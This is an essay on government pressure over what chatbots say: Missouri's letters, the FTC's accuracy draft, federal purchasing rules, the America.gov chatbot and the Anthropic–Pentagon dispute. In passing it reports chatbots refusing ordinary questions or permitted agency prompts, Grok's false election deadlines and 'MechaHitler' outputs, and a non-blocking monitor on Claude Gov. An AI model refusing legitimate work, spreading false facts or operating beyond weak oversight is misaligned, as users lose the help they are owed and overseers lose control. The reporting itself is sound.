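In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to the request "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Donald Trump last, according to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Microsoft's Copilot reportedly declined to rank anyone, but Bailey counted it among the chatbots that had given misleading answers.

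Bailey considered the right answer a matter of historical fact, because Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. But anyone who ranks presidents on antisemitism has to decide whether policy toward Israel counts, and weigh it against what Trump's critics cite, such as his 2022 dinner with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. No public record settles that, so Bailey was presenting a contested question as a factual error. He also complained that Gemini gave slanted answers about the country's founding, including its dates. A wrong date would be a factual error, but the announcement gives no example of one.

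Bailey relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which lets the attorney general investigate deceptive business practices. He argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so a distorted answer made the advertising false. He also suggested that they could lose the protection of Section 230. That threat was weaker, because a state attorney general cannot take the protection away and it may not cover text that a chatbot generates.

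Bailey demanded that the companies explain whether they had trained their systems to treat political viewpoints differently, and that they hand over internal records on how they select and filter inputs. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes a request for "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce "a deliberately curated response". Platformer pointed out that the request could cover nearly everything a developer has ever written about training.

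A respectable argument for the letters is that a company would be misleading its customers if it secretly trained its model to rank Trump last while advertising it as neutral, and only internal records could prove it. But one ranking from each chatbot is weak evidence of such a plan, since a model can learn to rank a president low from its training documents without anyone intending it. Bailey's choice of targets also casts doubt on his concern about antisemitism. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been calling itself "MechaHitler" that same month, yet Platformer noted that xAI had received no letter.

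Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general's authority over consumer fraud does not allow threats meant to change how a chatbot ranks the president. Bailey's announcement supports that view, because he used it to remind the companies of the millions of dollars they earn from Missourians, much as the Staten Island borough president had reminded the billboard owner of its income.

Missouri does not appear to have sued any of the four companies or published any records from them. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI two months after the letters. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the letters changed any answers, because a different ranking today could also come from a new model, a new prompt or ordinary variation between runs.

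### The ballot deadlines that Grok got wrong

A year before Missouri's letters, officials in five other states had complained about a chatbot's factual error. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on July 21, 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for putting a new candidate on the ballot had passed in nine states. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but screenshots spread the mistake much further, and Grok kept repeating it for more than a week.

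On August 5 the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, four Democrats and one Republican, asked Elon Musk to fix Grok. They wanted it to send people with voting questions to CanIVote.org, a nonpartisan site that state election officials run. Before the end of the month, X had Grok direct users who asked about elections to Vote.gov, a federal site.

State law sets ballot deadlines, so anyone could check who was right, and X gave up none of its values by conceding the point. The secretaries did not ask for internal documents or suggest that X had committed fraud. They had little power to punish X, since their offices run elections and do not regulate chatbots. X's remedy, a link to an official site, helps voters find the correct date but does not stop the model from giving a wrong one.

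Missouri could have asked for something similar without anyone having to decide which president should rank last. If Bailey thought the chatbots had left out the embassy move, he could have sent the companies the evidence and asked them to mention the move in answers about Trump's record.

### What the FTC proposed

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought to limit state regulation of AI. The order directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) released a draft on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month.

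The ban is in Section 5 of the FTC Act, the same law that Ferguson had invoked over Gmail's spam filter. The FTC builds its argument in four steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, openly and by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Reasonable consumers therefore expect a truthful answer to a factual question, and most of them do not check it.
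3. A developer that deliberately steers answers toward a goal its users neither requested nor expected is likely to deceive them, whatever its motive.
4. The developer can avoid this by disclosing the goal so prominently that users' expectations actually change.

The FTC gives the hypothetical example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". The law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), explains that the FTC would not treat hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, as deception in themselves. A company could still break the law by misstating how often they happen.

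The idea is persuasive. Even the FTC's critics at the think tank TechFreedom accept that it can be deceptive to hide a manufacturer's payment for a chatbot's mattress recommendation. A hidden political goal puts the user in much the same position, since the answer appears to address the user's question but serves somebody else's purpose, and the user has no good way to find out.

More people also depend on these answers than before. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that supports the proposal, cites Pew Research Center surveys which found that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and that 60 percent read the AI summaries in search results. People click on a source cited in those summaries about 1 percent of the time. The FTC would not ban any viewpoint.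 A company could build a socialist or nationalist chatbot as long as it told its customers.

### What the companies promised

The argument depends on the companies having made a promise, which the FTC found in their marketing. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes examples, including OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard" to make its systems more useful and reliable, xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking", and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

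Courts usually treat claims like these as puffery, or praise too vague to prove false. In 2020 a federal appeals court used this reasoning to reject a false advertising claim against YouTube by PragerU, a conservative media organization. YouTube had declared that everyone deserves a voice and then restricted some of PragerU's videos, but the judges found nothing measurable in the slogan. "Accurate" is more specific, though a court would still have to decide how many errors, and of what kind, would make it false.

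The FTC faced nearly the same question in 2004, when the activist group MoveOn asked it to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. Timothy Muris, the FTC's Republican chairman, refused because nobody could judge the slogan without judging the news. Szóka and colleagues add that encyclopedias have promised accuracy and freedom from political bias for more than a century, and that the FTC pursued their publishers only over sales practices.

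A 2020 case suggests which kinds of claims the FTC can challenge. The agency had sued Agora Financial over its ads for a book about reversing diabetes. A federal judge in Maryland declined to assess the book's medical theories, but found two claims in the ads that the FTC could challenge. One was that the method did not involve changing one's diet, although part of it was entirely about diet. The other was that science had proved the method worked in 28 days, when nobody had tested it.

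A narrower version of the FTC's theory would pass the same test. Suppose a developer advertises that it gives its chatbot no instructions about individual politicians, but uses a hidden system prompt to make it mention Senator Marsh's ethics fine whenever Marsh's name comes up. The FTC could prove the advertisement false by reading the prompt, without deciding whether Marsh is honest. TechFreedom claims that the agency cannot police promises of objectivity without policing objectivity. That is true of slogans like the ones the FTC quotes, but not of statements about how a company builds its product.

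The FTC's evidence about consumers is also weak. The FTC asserts that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. The figure comes from a Forbes article about an Anthropic study, in which 8.7 percent of users checked facts in their conversations with Claude. The study probably would not have counted someone who looked up the answer on another website. People who don't check may also be busy or indifferent, so their behavior is little evidence of whether they think the developer is neutral. A survey could measure this directly, but the FTC cited none.

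### Every model is steered

The most basic objection is technical. A joint comment by the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argues that accuracy has no clear meaning for a language model as a whole. Its meaning is clear for software that reads medical scans, because doctors can establish who was ill, but less clear for software that judges job applicants. Developers have to choose which answers to reward before a base model can hold a conversation, so they have no unsteered version to go back to. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, makes the same criticism.

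Single answers can still be accurate or inaccurate, as the three groups acknowledge. A developer that trained its model to give the wrong year for a battle would be deceiving users on any reasonable view. But the FTC is mainly worried about other subjects. In a footnote, it concedes that the line between bias and neutrality "may be difficult to draw" and offers one clear case, a system forced to put a single ideological goal above everything else. Hardly any well-known chatbot fits that description. If the FTC pursued only such systems, the policy would have almost no effect, and if it went further, developers would have to guess where the limit was.

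Developers can take a hint from the FTC's examples, in which it warns about "so-called 'equity'" and correcting historical injustices, both goals that conservatives associate with the left. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation regard this as discrimination against one viewpoint, and warn that a future commission could use the same power over what models say about vaccines or the climate. Other groups have already begun to propose more kinds of answers for the FTC to regulate. FDD, for example, wants it to require a label on answers that lean heavily on Russian, Chinese or Iranian state media.

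Opposition on the right is nearly as strong. The R Street Institute (2026), which favors free markets, agrees with the FTC that state AI laws burden interstate commerce and wants Congress to set a national framework. But it says Section 5 is not a "blank check" for policing speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the FTC's worry about state laws but urges the agency to show restraint about its own authority. TechFreedom reminded conservatives that in 1987 Ronald Reagan vetoed a bill to codify the Fairness Doctrine, a rule requiring broadcasters to cover public issues evenhandedly.

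Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC would probably reply that it is acting against misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply works for a false statement in an advertisement, but it works poorly if the only evidence of deception is that the chatbot's answers lean one way, because the agency would then have to decide what an unbiased answer looks like. Under *Moody*, the government may not correct what it considers an unfair balance of private speech.

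### A notice that admits to bias

It's hard to see what a developer would write in the disclosure that is meant to make the policy tolerable. Suppose OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should describe politicians' records but not rank politicians by honesty, and said so in its model specification. A user who asked for a ranking of senators would not get one, and few users have read the specification. The FTC warns that a disclosure buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The notice would have to be more prominent the further the behavior departed from what people expect.

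OpenAI could display the sentence "ChatGPT does not rank politicians by character," which is a plain fact about the product. But the FTC wants the notice to dispel the idea that the system aims to give the best answer possible. OpenAI would presumably believe that declining to rank people is the best answer, so it would have to describe its own judgment as a departure from accuracy. The Supreme Court lets the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about products, but an admission of ideology is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

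The ACLU (2026) points out that the FTC infers the promise from the "inherent value proposition" of AI systems as tools for solving problems, as well as from advertisements. A developer cannot withdraw a promise that the FTC finds in the nature of the product, so it must either change the model or publish the notice. The FTC could respond that it compels nobody because a company can always stop making the promise, but this would be a good answer only if the promise came from advertisements alone.

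Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation prefer a rule that would make commercial developers publish their system prompts. These prompts already exist, and publishing them does not require a company to take a position on its own bias. In a 2026 study, 89 percent of participants supported some openness of this kind. Publication would expose a hidden instruction about Marsh, but not a preference the model acquired in training.

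### The conflict with Colorado

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. It covered disparate impact, in which a neutral rule produces unequal outcomes. In the executive order, Trump named the law as one that might force models to give false results. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed those rules by the time the FTC published its draft. The FTC says the replacement raises similar problems because a developer might still be liable for discrimination by its customers.

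A hypothetical hiring tool shows what the two sides disagree about. It reviews 100 men and 100 women and recommends 50 of the men and 30 of the women, partly because it marks people down for gaps in employment. The vendor fears a lawsuit and quietly stops counting the gaps. The tool then recommends ten fewer men and ten more women, for a total of 40 each.

The FTC's case is strongest if the gaps really did predict poor work. Perhaps seven of the ten men would have done well in the job, compared with six of the ten women. The employer would then be worse off, having paid for the best predictions available without being told about the change.

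But the gaps may have reflected childcare rather than ability. In that case, perhaps eight of the ten women would have done well, and the change made the tool more accurate. The ACLU gives a real example of such a flaw in a LinkedIn algorithm, which favored men because they searched for jobs more aggressively, even though they were no better qualified. The FTC assumes that fairness rules reduce accuracy, while the ACLU tends to assume that they increase it. Which assumption is right depends on how the people hired performed, which the vendor would have to measure.

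The ACLU also argues that the FTC has confused speech with conduct. Choosing what a chatbot tells readers about history is an editorial decision, while rejecting a job applicant is an act that governments have long regulated. On this view, Colorado may regulate hiring software without restricting speech, and the FTC may act against inaccurate screening tools, as it did in a July 2026 settlement with RentGrow, which supplied landlords with faulty reports on prospective tenants. The ACLU is less persuasive about what consumers expect. It cites a survey in which 91 percent of British adults thought AI systems should treat people fairly, but that measures what people want, which may differ from what they expect.

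The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that federal law overrides Colorado's. Without an explicit instruction from Congress, a state law gives way only if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC's own remedy shows that a company can usually obey both. The vendor could stop counting employment gaps and tell the employer so, which would give Colorado its safeguard without deceiving anyone. The FTC's remaining argument, as Arnold & Porter describe it, is that laws like Colorado's push developers into changes too complicated to disclose properly. A court might accept that argument for a particular law after hearing evidence, but not on the FTC's assertion alone.

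The FTC does not appear to have adopted its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register entry describes it as a proposal and gives no effective date, and no final version seems to have followed by early December 2026. Even if adopted, the statement would create no new legal duty. It would tell companies how the agency reads existing law, and the FTC would still have to persuade a judge in each case.

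### Pressure without a winning case

Law firms began advising clients on the draft within weeks. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggested that companies consider whether their public claims match what they train their models to do, and whether they document their decisions about steering. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) described policy statements as normally the least binding kind of guidance, but still recommended a careful review of AI tools and disclosures. Some of this advice is useful, since a company ought to know whether its advertising is true. But the advice also encourages developers to change their products in response to a legal theory that no court has accepted.

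A developer can have a financial reason to change an answer that an official dislikes, even if it has done nothing illegal and is certain to win in court. Suppose an investigation would cost the developer $3 million in legal fees and staff time. Changing the answer would cost $50,000 and cut the chance of an investigation from 40 percent to 10 percent. The change would reduce the expected cost of an investigation by $900,000, or 18 times the cost of the change.

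For Google or Microsoft, $3 million is trivial, and embarrassment may matter more. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of letters like Missouri's. An official who obtains thousands of internal messages may find one in which an employee mocks conservatives, and can then publish it and demand a change of policy. In Platformer's view, most technology companies have decided to appease Republican officials quietly, though the three it contacted about the letters declined to comment or did not reply.

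Vague rules make the effect stronger. A developer that has to guess what the FTC will consider ideological will find it easier to avoid whole subjects than to remove only the illegal answers. A chatbot that declines to discuss presidents also gives an investigator less to quote. But refusing to answer does not fully protect a developer. Bailey wrote to Microsoft about a ranking that Copilot had reportedly refused to make.

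Quiet compliance could also break the FTC's own rule. The draft describes public pressure to "surreptitiously avoid politically inflammatory outputs" as one of the temptations developers face. If OpenAI had secretly trained ChatGPT to stop putting Trump last to satisfy Missouri, it would have been steering answers toward a goal its users had not requested and did not know about. The FTC considers a company's motive irrelevant and would not excuse a developer for obeying a state law, so it would have little reason to excuse one for obeying an attorney general's letter.

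## Government purchasing rules and the demand for neutral models

A government that buys AI systems can write the behavior it wants into a contract and buy from a competitor if the developer refuses. It can do this without proving that the developer deceived anyone. When the customer is as large as the US government, the contract's terms can change the product for other customers too.

Developers usually sell one trained model to all their customers, because each extra version needs its own training and testing. Suppose federal agencies pay a developer $300 million a year and want it to change how its model answers questions about race and sex. If the developer refused, it would lose that revenue. A separately trained government version would cost $150 million a year. Changing the model for everyone would cost $20 million, plus $50 million in lost sales to customers who preferred the old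 answers. This last option is the cheapest, so all customers, including high school students and foreign banks, would get the answers that federal officials asked for. If the lost sales came to $200 million instead, the separate version would be cheaper.

Federal purchases also affect what other companies buy. A firm that sells scheduling software to federal offices and private hospitals will usually want to use the same model for both. If only some models meet the federal terms, the firm has a reason to drop the rest, whose developers would then lose the hospitals' business too.

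### Two principles for federal models

President Trump set such terms on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, whose developers followed two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
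- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI", or diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

The order describes three failures without naming the developers. One model changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the pope when users asked for pictures of them, which matches images that Google's Gemini produced in early 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a factual error and the second is unequal treatment, so buyers of any political view could reasonably object to them. The third is a moral judgment that few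 people would defend.

All three of the order's examples show model behavior that mainly angers conservatives, and none shows a model slanting its answers to the right. The order's list of suspect concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are partly questions of evidence. If an analyst at a housing agency asks why two groups of mortgage applicants with similar finances got different results, a truthful answer may have to discuss discrimination.

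The neutrality rule is milder than the order's title suggests. It covers only intentional judgments, so a model could pick up a strong political leaning from its training documents and still comply. A developer can also satisfy the rule by disclosing its judgments in a system prompt, a model specification or test results. For example, OpenAI could tell ChatGPT not to rank politicians by character, as long as it published the instruction. The FTC's later draft on deception is stricter because it would require a notice prominent enough to change what users expect.

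If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the order makes the vendor pay the cost of taking the system out of use. That cost could be large for a chatbot that thousands of employees rely on. Trump left it to the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems.

### What a vendor must hand over

The details came on December 11, 2025, three weeks late, from Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as memorandum M-26-04, tells agencies to request four things whenever they seek bids for a language model:

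1. the developer's usage policy
2. a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores
3. tutorials or guides for users
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

Large developers already publish most of this material, and a general email inbox would satisfy the fourth requirement. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as matched questions about opposing political views. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. For example, a vendor that had adjusted a hiring tool to comply with Colorado's rules might have to tell federal buyers.

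Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. This protects trade secrets, and agencies lose little because nobody can identify a model's political leanings by reading its weights.

New contracts must require compliance with the principles, and agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts before extending them. Vought also told agencies to label these requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report biased answers. Agencies do not have to apply the memorandum to national security systems but are encouraged to do so where practicable. The memorandum expires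 in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Vought set no passing score, so if a vendor's tests show that a model treats 92 of 100 matched pairs of political questions evenly, one agency could accept the model and another could reject it.

### The GSA's stricter draft

The clearest evidence of how agencies interpreted these rules comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the rest of the government can use. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft clause for those contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) went well beyond the president's order:

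| | Executive order | GSA's March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional political judgments | Allowed if the user prompts them or can readily find out about them | Forbidden, with no stated exception |
| Time to fix a violation before termination | A reasonable period | None specified |
| Testing | Left to the budget office's guidance | The government may run its own tests at any time and keep the methods secret |
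| The vendor's own usage rules | Not mentioned | Not a valid reason for the model to refuse a request |

Under the draft, OpenAI could no longer protect its rule about politicians by publishing it, because an official who considered the rule ideological could still call it a violation. The GSA might not have read its draft so strictly. The section on testing refers to "unsolicited ideological content", which suggests that the agency would tolerate opinions users had asked for. But a vendor would have had to rely on officials' goodwill for that reading.

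The ban on refusals would have affected more than politics. For example, an agency could have asked a chatbot for unflattering profiles of the journalists who cover it and, if the request was lawful, insisted on an answer even if the developer's usage policy forbade it. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic for similar freedom in military work. The GSA added that the ban did not require a vendor to retrain its model or alter its weights. A vendor would therefore have had to remove a refusal imposed by a filter or system prompt, but could have kept the same refusal if the model had learned it in training.

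Contractors objected, and the GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Industry pressure led the GSA to soften the terms in a revised version released on June 17. The revision capped the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs, protected trade secrets, and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also applied only where a language model would process government data, though the law firm PilieroMazza found the obligations for those contracts more detailed and easier to enforce. The GSA took comments on this version until August 3.

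It is unclear whether any agency has refused a model for failing the two principles. Vought did not require agencies to announce refusals. He also let them use vendors' disclosures to compare bids, so a developer could lose a contract because of its model's answers about race and never learn the reason. The government has accepted at least one model with an embarrassing history. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" two weeks before Trump signed the order, and the public chatbot that the government launched in September 2026 runs on Grok and Gemini.

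### The buyer's right to choose

The case for the order is that every buyer specifies what it buys, and a government has good reasons to want a neutral model. An agency that answers veterans' questions about their benefits speaks for the whole public, and it has no use for software that adds its developer's politics. Trump's order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, a limit that the FTC's draft does not include. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline the contract and keep its model as it is.

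This defense is convincing for the copy of the model that the government uses, but weaker when the terms affect what the developer tells everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that receive federal AIDS money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded program. A court might apply the same distinction to AI contracts. The order comes close to controlling speech outside the contract because it requires agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and developers usually train one model for all their customers.

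The main objection, which also applies to the FTC's draft, is that a vague standard leaves companies guessing what officials like. Trump's order contains many hints, all of which suggest that officials dislike left-leaning answers. Vought made the neutrality principle more evenhanded by dropping the words "such as DEI" when he restated it, but the GSA's March draft put diversity, equity and inclusion back as its only example of a dogma. A careful vendor would conclude that a left-leaning answer puts its contract at greater risk than a right-leaning one, even though the principle forbids both.

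Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a precise rule would need a list of correct answers to political questions. A government that wrote such a list would control much more than it does under a general principle. The order tells the budget office to avoid overly detailed rules and let vendors find their own ways to comply. This helps developers, but it also gives each agency's officials more room to apply their own views.

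Secret tests would make the guessing worse. Agencies have a fair reason to keep test questions private, since a developer could train its model to pass them and leave its other answers unchanged, but this doesn't justify hiding the scoring method. An agency could publish that method, along with sample questions that test for bias against each party, and withhold only the final set. Developers already run their own neutrality tests, so vendors and agencies could compare results. A vendor could then dispute a low score, which it can't do without seeing how officials reached it.

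### Would a developer keep a separate government version?

In the earlier example, the $150 million pays for training a separate model, while a separate system prompt costs almost nothing by comparison. If officials want a chatbot to avoid opinions on abortion, a few sentences in the government's prompt may be enough, and other customers will notice no difference.

Prompts are less reliable at overriding habits that a model acquired in training. An agency that ran thousands of automated questions would probably find cases in which the model still showed the old habit. The developer would then have to retrain the model, and would have more reason to offer a single version to everyone.

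The GSA's March draft would have pushed developers both toward keeping government versions separate and toward selling the same neutral model to everyone. If a vendor customized a model for the government under the contract, only the government could have used it, and the vendor could not have used the work for other customers. But vendors would have kept their rights in anything they developed independently, so a developer that expected to need a more neutral model could have trained it first, sold it to everyone, and then bid for the federal contract.

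Developers will most likely use the same model for government and private customers, with separate prompts and filters for each. Most changes the government wants would then not affect private customers, but those that require retraining the model would.

### America.gov and the 2020 election

The government's own chatbot, America.gov, is such an arrangement. Trump launched it on September 29, 2026, as a single place to ask about federal services, and it draws on about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the GSA runs it. Stan (2026) reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok power the chatbot, and that Google confirmed its part.

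Those websites often contradict the president. On launch day, the Associated Press asked the chatbot about several of his favorite subjects, and Weissert (2026) recorded the replies in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. The chatbot replied that there was no official evidence that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 result, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent global warming was largely due to human emissions. Legum (2026) got similar corrections about vaccines, farm bankruptcies and drug prices in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*.

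The answers then began to change, and change back:

| When | What reporters found |
|---|---|
| September 29, morning | The chatbot contradicted Trump on the 2020 election and grocery prices |
| During Trump's launch speech | It refused to discuss the 2020 election, his impeachments or his felony convictions |
| That afternoon | It refused the question about grocery prices |
| That evening | It was answering such questions again |
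| September 30, about 9:15 a.m. | It refused to tell an Axios reporter who won in 2020, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had |
| September 30, late afternoon | It told the same reporter that Biden had won |

The chatbot still corrected some claims during the refusals on September 30. It would not say whether there had been widespread fraud in 2020, but it rejected Trump's claim that the country had suffered its worst inflation ever under Biden, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). But CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found that day that the chatbot would no longer answer a similar question about inflation, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). Both reports can be accurate, since different users were getting different answers. By late afternoon the chatbot was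 again confirming that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and that people had broken into the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

Nobody has established who ordered the change, or whether anyone did. Several headlines blamed the White House, but Dale wrote only that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot. The White House said that America.gov would "continue to be updated" with accurate information, which neither confirms nor denies that it ordered the change. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) quotes David Nesting, a former federal technology official, on some innocent explanations. A question might be so close to the limit of what the model treats as too political that its answer varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle the question differently. The site may also reuse stored answers for up to two hours.

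These explanations could account for two reporters getting different answers at the same time, but they fit the first day less well. Several news organizations got direct answers in the morning and refusals within hours, both on a range of subjects. A new instruction or filter more naturally explains such a sudden change. The return to normal answers that evening suggests that somebody reversed or adjusted the change, perhaps because it had blocked ordinary questions about prices. The GSA could settle the matter by publishing the chatbot's instructions with the time of each edit.

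It has not done so. Lotz asked the GSA about the chatbot's guardrails and got no immediate answer, and the chatbot replied, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions." Under Vought's memorandum, a federal agency could ask a vendor for this information. A vendor whose model would not say who won the 2020 election would also have trouble complying with the truth-seeking principle. But the contract terms bind vendors, and neither the order nor the memorandum requires an agency to disclose instructions it adds to a model after buying it. The order also gives members of the public no right to enforce it.

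One instruction is public, because on the day of the launch Trump signed another order telling agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A week later Schrader (2026), in *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words*, put about 40 questions to America.gov on art and copyright. The chatbot rejected three false premises Schrader had planted, but declined to say whether Trump had ever been sued over art, calling the sitting president "a private individual". When it summarized pages from the National Endowment for the Arts and the Copyright Office, it changed "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence". When asked for an exact quotation, it restored the endowment's words and explained that it followed the president's order in its own wording. The substitution is much better evidence of steering than the election answers, because anyone can compare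 the order, the agencies' pages and the chatbot's summaries.

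## Punishing a developer that refuses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The GSA softened its draft clause when contractors objected, but the government responded much more harshly in early 2026 when Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon wanted. On February 27, the day after the company publicly explained its refusal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government could do this.

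### Two limits in a contract

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security work. Their usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike on its own.

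Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Pentagon practical reasons for both limits. He said Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given how grave a mistake could be. He also said that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic had a moral reason too, because it considered the limits essential to its founding purpose.

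The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an officer had used Claude Gov to sift through millions of Americans' phone records, the company would have had to learn about it some other way and then complain or sue.

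Values trained into a model work differently from contract limits, because the model may decline a task that the contract permits. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Because the two limits in the Pentagon's contract did not determine what Claude Gov would refuse, deleting them would not have guaranteed that it obeyed.

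### The ultimatum and the orders

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied in a public statement on February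 26 that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

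Several agencies began cutting off access that day. On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation, which relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to go to two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under one of them go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the rest of the case. On March 26 she issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation before her, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," according to the think tank AEI. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in a 59-page opinion.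 The main exception was its claim that Trump had exceeded his authority.

### The retaliation test

A company that accuses the government of retaliation has to prove three things:

1. It engaged in speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial reason for the response.

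The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have. Suppose two developers refuse the Pentagon's term, one in a private email and the other in a newspaper interview. If the Pentagon would have blacklisted both, the interview made no difference to its decision.

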